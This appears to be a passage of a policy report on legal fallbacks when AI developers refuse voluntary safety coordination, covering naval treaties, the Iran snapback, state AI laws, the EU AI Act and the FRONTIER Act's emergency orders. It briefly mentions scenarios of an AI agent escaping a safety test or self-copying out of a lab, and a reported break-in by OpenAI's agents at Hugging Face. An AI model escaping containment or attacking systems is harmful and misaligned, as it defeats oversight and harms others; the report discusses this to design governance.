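By early 1938 the members suspected that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, but they couldn't prove it. Johnson told Washington in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the French government had been unable to confirm the reports. In March Hull conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence". The members had asked Japan for assurances, which it refused to give. In its formal note, summarised in Papers Past's *Naval Force*, Britain gave the reports as its reason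 and said that after Japan's refusal it had no alternative but to regard them as substantially correct. Hull had suggested citing the refusal instead.

The members thus used a refusal to answer as evidence of the danger they could not observe. They were right to be suspicious, because Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of well over 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. But the inference was risky. Japanese naval circles explained that a weaker navy needs secrecy, which would have been just as true if Japan had been building nothing unusual. An AI company that guards its trade secrets could give a similar explanation, so it would be safer to let a refusal justify an inspection than a ban.

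On 30 June 1938, after three months of talks, the three members raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit. Duff Cooper, the navy minister, told Parliament that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the members could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain announced that it would stay within 40,000 tons for the present. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined the three-power protocol in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

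The clause did not restrain Japan, so it was not a fallback in the sense used here, but it did preserve a looser agreement among the others. Hull had insisted in March that the United States did not intend to accept any upper limit on the size of battleships or their guns, yet it later signed limits on both. The limits on aircraft carriers and submarines also survived, as did the exchange of building plans. War ended the arrangement in September 1939, after 14 months, so nobody knows how long it would otherwise have lasted.

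An escalator clause gives a nervous member an option besides staying or leaving. In the earlier example, a member that stood to lose 10 and valued deferral at 3 needed a 0.7 chance that someone would stop the refuser. Suppose looser limits cut its loss to 4 and the value of deferring to 2. The required chance falls to 0.5, and the member is more likely to stay. But if deferring under the looser limits is worth only 1, the required chance rises to 0.75, because the members have given up most of what made the agreement worthwhile. OpenAI's clause about lowering its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system is a kind of escalator clause. It has conditions, but they don't include consulting other developers for three months first.

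### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through resolution 2231. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without Russia or China blocking the move, and the resolution's "snapback" mechanism made this possible.

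Any state participating in the deal could notify the Council that it believed Iran was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted the resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

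This reversed the usual effect of a veto. The Council normally needs a resolution to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto it. Here the Council needed a resolution to keep sanctions off, so a single permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that resolution. Sievers and Daws (2020) point out in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention* that the sanctions would also return if the resolution got too few votes. They compare this arrangement with a practice in some of the Council's sanctions committees, where a decision takes effect unless all the members reject it.

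The United States was the first to try to use the mechanism, although it had left the deal in 2018. On 14 August 2020 the Council rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, according to the Arms Control Association. Six days later the United States notified the Council of Iran's non-performance. It argued in a legal memorandum, UN (2020), that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal could not remove its right to start the process. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members wrote that it no longer had that right, according to the United States Institute of Peace. The Council's president declined to take further action, and most governments disregarded the attempt.

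The drafters made the snapback very hard to block once a participant started it, but they left room for a dispute about who counted as a participant. A fallback for AI could have the same problem if a law gave "the responsible agency" the power to trigger it and two agencies both claimed to be that agency, or neither did.

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim, since all three were still in the deal. In January 2020 they had formally complained about Iran's conduct, but they held off for more than five years while diplomacy continued. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, 51 days before resolution 2231 was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted against extending the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the UN.

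Russia and China maintain that the snapback was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good when the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and the United States treat the sanctions as binding on every UN member. The dispute has practical effects because the Council's ordinary procedures still apply to the bodies that monitor the sanctions. The committee in charge has no chair and cannot work, and Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that France, Germany, Britain and the United States could now set up their own monitoring team.

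The reversed veto could restore the sanctions but couldn't make anyone help enforce them. An AI law that automatically suspended a model would have a similar weakness if Congress had to approve new funding before inspectors could check the suspension.

| Part | Naval treaty, Article 4 | Naval treaty, Article 25 | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A power does not accept the 14-inch limit | A non-member authorises, builds or acquires an oversized ship | Iran does not keep its commitments |
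| Threshold | One such power is enough | A member thinks its security requires a response | A participant believes the failure is "significant" |
| Decider | Nobody | Each member for itself | Any participant, unless the Council votes for relief |
| Time allowed | Until 1 April 1937 at the latest | Three months | 30 days |
| Action | 16-inch guns for all members | Members may exceed the limits | Earlier sanctions return |
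| Way back | None before the treaty's expiry in 1942 | None before 1942, except by agreement | A new resolution, which any permanent member can veto |

All three triggers are weakest at lifting penalties once the target complies. Iran could not regain sanctions relief just by complying again, because the Council would have to adopt a new resolution. A refuser therefore has less reason to change its mind. A suspended developer should be able to end its suspension by doing what it originally refused to do.

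### False alarms

Evidence that a developer has crossed a threshold will sometimes be wrong, and errors matter most when real cases are rare. Suppose officials investigate 1,000 suspected cases, of which 20 are real. Their test catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 18 real cases and 49 of the 980 innocent ones, so only 18 of the 67 positive results, about 27%, are correct.

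If officials then apply a second test with the same error rates to those 67, about 16 real cases and two or three innocent ones will fail it too. About 87% of the developers that fail both tests are therefore real cases. But requiring a developer to fail both tests raises the number of real cases missed from two to nearly four of the 20.

The tests must be independent for this to work, because running the same benchmark twice would mostly repeat the same mistakes. A better pair might be a test of the model and a check of the developer's computing records.

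How accurate a trigger needs to be depends on the action it sets off. If officials act after one positive result, they issue 49 wrongful orders for every 18 justified ones, so acting makes sense only if a justified order prevents at least 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongful one causes. An order to let in inspectors could easily meet that standard. A ban on a company's biggest product of the year might not, and officials could wait for the second test before imposing one.

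A refusal can also make a positive result on a single test more reliable. If 20% of the developers that refuse a specific request are hiding something, rather than 2%, a positive result is right about 82% of the time. But nobody knows the true percentage, and it would fall if more developers refused on principle.

### What a delay costs

Each additional check takes time, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

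At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(d/3.6) in d months. They would grow about 1.5 times during a 60-day process and about 10 times over a year. If the best model at the start could handle a 20-hour task, the best model could handle a task of about 29 hours after 60 days and about 200 hours after a year.

At this rate, the snapback's 30-day waiting period would allow growth by a factor of about 1.2, and the three months of consultation in 1938 would allow a factor of about 1.8. Three months mattered little for a battleship like the *Yamato*, which took four years to build.

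These figures only approximate a refuser's gain. METR (2026) explains that a time horizon reflects how long tasks take a human, not how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish much faster. Most of the tasks are also software tasks, which may not match what customers pay for. The measurements are imprecise, too. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. Small changes in the doubling time also add up. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean growth of about 17 times in a year rather than 10.

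More importantly, the trend describes the best models, and a particular refuser may improve faster or slower. Its advantage also depends on what the other developers have stopped doing. If they have only delayed a release, their research continues and the refuser gains customers more than capability, but if they have paused training, it may gain both. The estimate is best used as a warning against slow procedures. A year-long hearing would end too late to stop a refuser a few months behind the frontier, while a 60-day process might work if officials can freeze the model's release in the meantime.

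### Guards against misuse

Officials can quickly misuse a power that takes little time to invoke. Three common safeguards against this are an expiry date, court review and the consent of a second agency.

Expiry dates can apply to an order or to the power to issue one. An order that lapses after 30 days limits the damage of a mistake without delaying the government's initial response. Officials may renew such orders routinely, but a law can make renewal harder by requiring new evidence each time. An expiry date on the power makes the legislature reconsider it, but can also push officials to use the power before they lose it. The Europeans triggered snapback after years of waiting, less than two months before their power to do so expired.

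Court review is the best protection against an order with no legal basis, but someone has to bear the burden of the delay. In Texas, oil producers that sued could keep pumping for six months to two years. If a court suspended an order against an AI developer for six months, that would be enough time for time horizons to roughly triple while the developer carried on. If the order stayed in force during the review, an innocent developer would lose those six months. A reasonable compromise would be to let an order take effect at once but lapse after perhaps 14 days unless a judge confirms it. The judge would need to see the government's reasons, which the Commerce Department never gave for its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

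Requiring a second agency's consent affects error rates in the same way as requiring a second test. If each of two agencies would approve 5% of unjustified orders and 90% of justified ones, and they judged independently, requiring both to consent would let through 0.25% of unjustified orders and 81% of justified ones. But two departments whose heads both answer to the president are not very independent, particularly when the president has already taken a side. Consent is also the easiest safeguard to use to block orders, since an agency can stop one by doing nothing. A law could follow the snapback's example and let the order take effect unless the second agency objects within, say, five days.

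An automatic expiry and quick court review are probably enough safeguards for a short suspension. An order to delete a model or shut down a data centre is much harder to undo, so it makes sense to require a second agency's consent first.

### Agreeing on responses before a shock

A government can't write a trigger for every emergency, and some responses will have to come from developers, cloud providers and others. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes that they work out and share those responses in advance. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself. For each scenario, each participant would file an "if-then" plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

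Suppose that in one scenario an AI agent escapes a safety test and attacks another company. One developer might promise to pause training of similar models for 14 days and give CAISI its records within 48 hours. A cloud provider might promise to cut off the agent's computing power within an hour. If the provider's plan would also erase the records the developer had promised, the authority could spot the conflict before an actual attack.

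Existing company frameworks mostly describe what a developer will do about its own models. Mengesha argues that this leaves each developer guessing what the others will do. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped investing in prevention when they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay. Filed plans would help most in an assurance game, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could file a good plan and ignore it.

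Under Mengesha's proposal, a good plan could earn a participant access to government contracts or public computing power, and a participant that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, refusing gained a developer 1, so a bond of 2 with a 60% chance of forfeiture, an expected loss of 1.2, would be enough to deter refusal. A developer that plans to refuse would rather not post a bond, so the contracts would have to be valuable enough to make it join.

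Companies have reasons to resist filing precise plans, which limit their freedom in a crisis and reveal to competitors how they will behave, although Mengesha would allow the authority to restrict access to the filings. Some might file impressive plans they cannot carry out. Badly set triggers would also cause trouble, because participants would stop taking them seriously after repeated false alarms. Mengesha accepts that no such scheme can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but argues that an imperfect scheme now is better than a perfect one later. That is plausible for accidents, where most developers want to help and mainly need to know what the others will do, but much less convincing for a developer determined to refuse, which has no reason to file a plan that would stop it.

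## Reporting laws and emergency orders

A government can't respond to a refusal it doesn't know about, and a developer that plans to refuse has no reason to volunteer the evidence. Reporting laws therefore have to come before any power to stop a model. Suppose a nervous member will stay only if p, the chance that someone stops a refuser in time, is at least 0.7, and officials would stop 90% of the refusers they knew about. Officials would then have to detect about 78% of refusals. If they detected only half, p would be 0.45 and the member would leave, however severe the penalties were.

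### The American duty that lapsed

The United States required some AI companies to report to the government from 2023 to 2025. President Biden created this duty with Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. He issued it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too. Anyone who wilfully failed to comply with the act could be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

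The duty applied to every company above the threshold, including any that had rejected every voluntary commitment. It also covered planned training, which would have helped officials check a pause in training. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, with each covering the company's plans for the next six months. It had not finalized that rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

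The duty existed only through the order, so ending it did not require Congress to repeal anything. Suppose that in autumn 2024 a developer estimated p at 0.8 with the order in force and zero without it, and thought there was an even chance that the next president would revoke it. Its estimate of p for any deferral that ran past January would then be only 0.4. Trump's own order on voluntary testing has the same weakness, since a later president can revoke it just as easily.

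### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers above the revenue threshold.

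New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature dropped this ban during negotiations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois lawmakers had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by the time a federal draft on the same subject appeared in early June 2026.

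These laws apply even to developers that stay out of voluntary schemes. But neither the California nor the New York law lets an official stop a model, and under both, officials find out late that a developer has refused outside testing. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's release report to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the model, so officials could first learn of a refusal on the day the model goes on sale.

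The definition of an incident also leaves gaps. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a computer break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face would normally fall outside that part of the definition. A developer that turned down a request from CAISI, the federal testing unit, and kept training would have no incident to report either.

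### The European Union's statute and its code

The EU AI Act shows how a statute can back up a voluntary scheme. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents without undue delay. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can receive notice before training ends. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

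In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter sets specific deadlines for "undue delay", ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

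Meta must still comply with the act, as must xAI in the areas covered by the two chapters it rejected. A company that does not follow the code must show by other adequate means that it meets its duties, and the Commission has warned that such companies may face more requests for information. Refusing the code therefore saves a company much less than refusing the White House accord, which no law backs. Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary agreements uses q for the probability that a mandatory rule follows a refusal, and here q is already 1. A company should sign if following the code costs no more than proving its compliance another way.

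The Commission's powers resemble an enforcement pyramid. It can demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including to its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or denying access to a model. A refusal to cooperate therefore leads first to a fine or an inspection, and officials can act without proving that the model is dangerous.

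The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show how it would handle a large developer that resisted. It also has limited leverage over a company willing to leave the European market. A developer can keep a model out of Europe and sell it in the United States, losing European customers but keeping its lead over American rivals.

### The FRONTIER Act

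The United States has no federal equivalent, but a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would create one. As introduced on 23 July 2026, the bill divides developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above theirs in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
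| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor each year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

None of these duties depends on joining a voluntary scheme. The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Most violations of the reporting duties would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which could apply again for each day the violation continued.

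A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering. Registration is much less demanding than a licence, because the company would only have to file its name, offices, main owners and contacts and pay a fee. Unlike the Biden order, it would not require the company to describe its training runs. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is less than half a percent of the minimum AI spending that puts a company in this tier. The attorney general could also seek a court injunction, which would be a much stronger threat.

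#### Licensed verifiers

The most original part of the bill is its system of independent verification organisations, which a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license. Each very large developer would hire its own verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would examine the developer's internal use of models as well as its public releases, and report at least every six months to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to assess that plan. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days.

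If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. This is a clear advantage over the White House accord, under which auditors report to a committee of the developer's own board. But the 72 hours start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a developer could prevent a referral by hiding the evidence. Denying the verifier access would break the law and incur the daily penalty.

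Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition among verifiers to reward quality, since no developer wants one with a reputation for slow or incompetent work. Competition could also reward leniency, because developers choose and pay their own verifiers. The bill tries to prevent this by setting conflict-of-interest rules and requiring the under secretary to revoke the licences of verifiers that fail in specified ways.

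Verifiers would apply a loose standard. They would accept a developer's precautions if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so a verifier that compared only the expected values would have to approve it.

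King supports the bill but points out two gaps in its thresholds. The first is that a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as very large, so a research company with little revenue could spend far more than $10 billion without needing a verifier. If its revenue were below $50 million, it would not even count as large. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to register or publish anything unless it deployed a model. Such a company could be the kind the others fear, one that refuses to coordinate and works in secret. The second gap is that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods allowed dangerous models to be trained with less computing power.

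The duties would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, officials would have until 28 August to set up the incident-reporting system, and large developers would not have to register until March 2028. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first licence, so if that licence came in November 2027, the duty would start in November 2028. The secretary's emergency power has no such delay, so it could be in force for 20 months before developers had to have the verifiers who are meant to alert the secretary.

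### The section 8 emergency order

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover all three tiers, including small companies without a verifier. An order could apply to a whole model or only to particular users, uses or means of access.

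The secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger were too imminent to wait. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. If it arrived on 1 June, the developer would have until 11 June to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would expire by 16 July.

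To continue the suspension, the secretary would have to issue a final order, with a written finding and reasons, while the provisional one was still in effect. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk had passed. Compliance would therefore be enough to end the penalty, unlike under the Iran snapback.

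Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, or about $300 million for a violation that lasted a month. A company might accept that if it expected to gain a decisive lead. Its executives would be less willing to accept the criminal penalty, which is up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully broke an order.

Section 8 is a limited fallback for voluntary deferral because only danger triggers it. The secretary could not suspend a model merely because its developer had refused a government test or abandoned a pause that its rivals were observing. If that developer's model seemed safe, section 8 would not help the rivals, even though they might be losing customers to it.

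However, the trigger is broader than its name suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An *imminent* catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the disaster itself is not close. A secretary could argue that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon already meets the definition, even if nobody has tried to use it that way, though a court might well insist on more urgency.

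### Other proposals for stopping a model

Several other proposals would let officials examine or stop models, but they differ on when officials could act and whether officials would need anyone's permission.

| Proposal | When it applies | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Suspension for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods |
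| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | A judge | The government can block the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of homeland security | The systems must shut down |
| Secure AI Act | Before every covered release | Nobody | The NSA gets access for at least 21 days |
| American AI Security Act | Before every covered release | NSA | Review for 30 days, or 60 with an extension; release generally depends on following recommendations |

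Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill in Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to be licensed. Its court test would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by the secretary, but a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, and a court needs longer than that to hear evidence. The test could still work if a judge could freeze a release within hours while considering the case.

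Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This ability would be useful under any of these proposals, since a developer can't obey a shutdown order without it. But the power to order a shutdown applies only after the systems have caused serious harm, so it would do little to reassure developers that want a rival stopped before then.

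The two bills that apply before every release would be ordinary regulation, not fallbacks. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act is the weaker one. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that it would not require government approval or force a company to fix what the NSA found. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would generally allow a release only if the developer followed the NSA's recommendations. The developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would stop the NSA from blocking a model through inaction, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through.

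Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes furthest on training. Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training runs. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of these measures, the wait would matter most for conditional cooperation, because a company could slow down at a critical moment without relying on its American rivals to do the same voluntarily. The evaluators could check that each company was waiting, which no existing state law allows.

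### What happened in Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, spent the summer negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that the committee could not take up a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

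On the same day, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have given the government access to frontier models 45 days before their release. He had argued in July that the country could not leave safety "to the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Cruz objected to the request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A single objection defeats such a request, so the outcome does not show how a vote would have gone. Cruz does not seem to oppose all AI legislation, and said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

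The FRONTIER Act has broader support, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but it has also moved slowly. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, pressed for committee action in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

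Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan may advance the bill without him. But if Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

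### State preemption

One change in Trahan's rewrite concerns preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets.

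Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues that states could define AI products differently and that smaller businesses would find the differences especially costly (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The concern is reasonable, but the cost to small businesses is a weak argument for preempting laws that cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

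State lawmakers reply that they acted because Congress had not. In June, 203 of them from 42 states opposed an earlier federal draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. His own frontier safety bill had died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects than the earlier freeze, but it does not expire.

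Another problem is that the clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the federal incident-reporting system could take another 180 days and the duty to publish frameworks a year. If courts read the clause as Trahan's office did, the state duties would end before the federal ones began. For several months, developers might have no legal duty in the United States to report critical incidents to a regulator. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty took effect.

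*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, raises a related danger: Congress could displace the state laws with a federal statute that might not survive in court. It also criticises the bill for dropping the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could still report safety incidents confidentially, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them. This is a serious omission in a law meant to detect refusals, because employees may be the only people who know that a developer has secretly resumed a training run.

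On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would remove most of the timing problem, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, yet SB 53 protects whistleblowers. A court could compare the laws provision by provision, but companies would then face the mix of state and federal rules they want to avoid.

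### Executive discretion

The other main objection is that an emergency power gives too much discretion to officials who have used their existing powers erratically. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They were responding to the government's treatment of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer.

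Section 8 would improve on this in some ways. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used an older power for that purpose. But the limit depends on the reason for the action, and a future secretary could issue an order like the unexplained one on Anthropic's models in June and describe it as a matter of foreign intelligence or export policy.

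The provisional order is the part most open to abuse. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review it until the secretary issued a final order. A secretary could suspend a company's new model for 45 days, long enough to ruin a product launch, then let the order expire without ever having to defend it before a judge. The bill would not require the secretary to publish the provisional order either. The secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, which limits the damage but does not compensate the company. A version of Anthropic's court test, with a judge confirming each provisional order soon after it took effect, would provide the missing review without slowing the secretary down.

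The secretary would not need anyone else's agreement either. The secretary would only have to consult the under secretary, whom the secretary appoints, and could choose the officer who conducts the hearing. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, shows why this worries critics. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his department's decisions, according to Lau and colleagues. Competitors and the public would have reason to doubt an unexplained order from an official in that position, even though an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

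### Liability protection for joining

A government can also reward developers for cooperating. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models, while developers that did not join would keep their ordinary liability. The FRONTIER Act instead gives licensed verifiers near-total immunity for harm from the models they assess, but gives developers no protection.

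A developer should join if the protection is worth more than the cost of oversight. Suppose it sees a 2% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion in damages, an expected cost of $100 million a year. If certification halves that expected cost, the developer should accept oversight costing up to $50 million a year. For a smaller rival that faces the same risk but has only $1 billion to lose before it goes bankrupt, the protection is worth just $10 million a year, so it will probably stay out. The protection would therefore attract rich companies more easily than a reckless start-up with little to lose.

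The protection could also appeal most to careless companies. If poor safeguards raised the first developer's annual risk from 2% to 6%, the same protection would be worth $150 million. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme likewise attracted companies with worse pollution records than others in their sector. A certifying body would need to inspect its members closely and expel those that failed, or it would mainly shield dangerous developers from the people they harmed.

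The reward is also worth little if developers don't expect to lose in court. Congress could change that by making liability clearer. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. If such a law doubled the first developer's original risk to 4%, certification would be worth $100 million a year instead of $50 million. Congress would have to decide whether certification covered these new claims, because victims would be less likely to receive compensation for any claim it covered.

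## Export controls and other executive powers

In June 2026 no federal law let officials stop a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models through export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals. Earlier that year the Pentagon had used procurement law against the same company. Both departments acted quickly, but Congress designed neither power to support voluntary deferral, and the Pentagon used its power against a company that was showing restraint.

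### How export control works

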